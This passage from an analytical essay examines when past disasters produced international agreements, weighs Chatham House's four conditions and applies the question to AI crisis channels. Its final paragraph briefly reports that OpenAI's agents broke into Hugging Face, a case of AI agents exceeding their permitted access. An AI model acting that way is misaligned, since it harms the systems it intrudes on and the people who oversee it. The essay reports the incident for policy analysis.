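| SARS epidemic, 2003 | Revised, binding health regulations | 2 years |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Financial Stability Board and stricter bank standards | 1 to 2 years |
| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | 6 months |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Almost nothing | – |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Pandemic Agreement, still incomplete | More than 5 years |

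The size of the disaster doesn't explain the differences. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost an estimated $8 billion worldwide.

Chatham House studied the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 and concluded that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is clear, it harms all major powers about equally, people accept the experts' authority, and institutions that can act already exist. The financial crisis met all four conditions, since banks failed in every large economy and central banks already worked together. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments argued over the virus's origin and competed for vaccines. WannaCry led Britain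 to reorganise its response to cyberattacks, but no international body had the authority to do the same worldwide.

The four conditions are plausible causes, but three cases are too few to establish them. Chatham House also chose its cases partly because the responses differed. It already knew the outcomes when it judged whether each problem had been clear, and a success can make the cause look clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Another possible explanation for the lack of a treaty after Fukushima is that the conventions adopted after Chernobyl already covered the most obvious gaps.

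A fairer test would start with a list of all serious technological accidents over several decades. Researchers who did not know what followed would score each accident on the four conditions, and other researchers would count how many accidents led to an agreement. The test would also need to count agreements that states reached without a disaster, such as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Nobody appears to have done this for AI's closest precedents, so the claim that a crisis will bring cooperation is still mostly a guess.

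The evidence for preparation is somewhat better, because it includes the work negotiators could already draw on when a disaster struck. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting releases across borders in 1985, a year before Chernobyl, so the drafters of the convention had a text to build on. Governments had been revising the health regulations since 1995, eight years before SARS. In both cases the disaster mainly sped up work that had stalled or moved slowly.

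AI shocks fit this pattern only loosely. The US-China channel followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the two governments had already announced an AI dialogue after their summit in May. Elmgren and Koh attribute the change in American policy to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had not yet caused a disaster. Before the next accident, officials could fill in the channel's missing details, starting with the names of the people who would answer a call.
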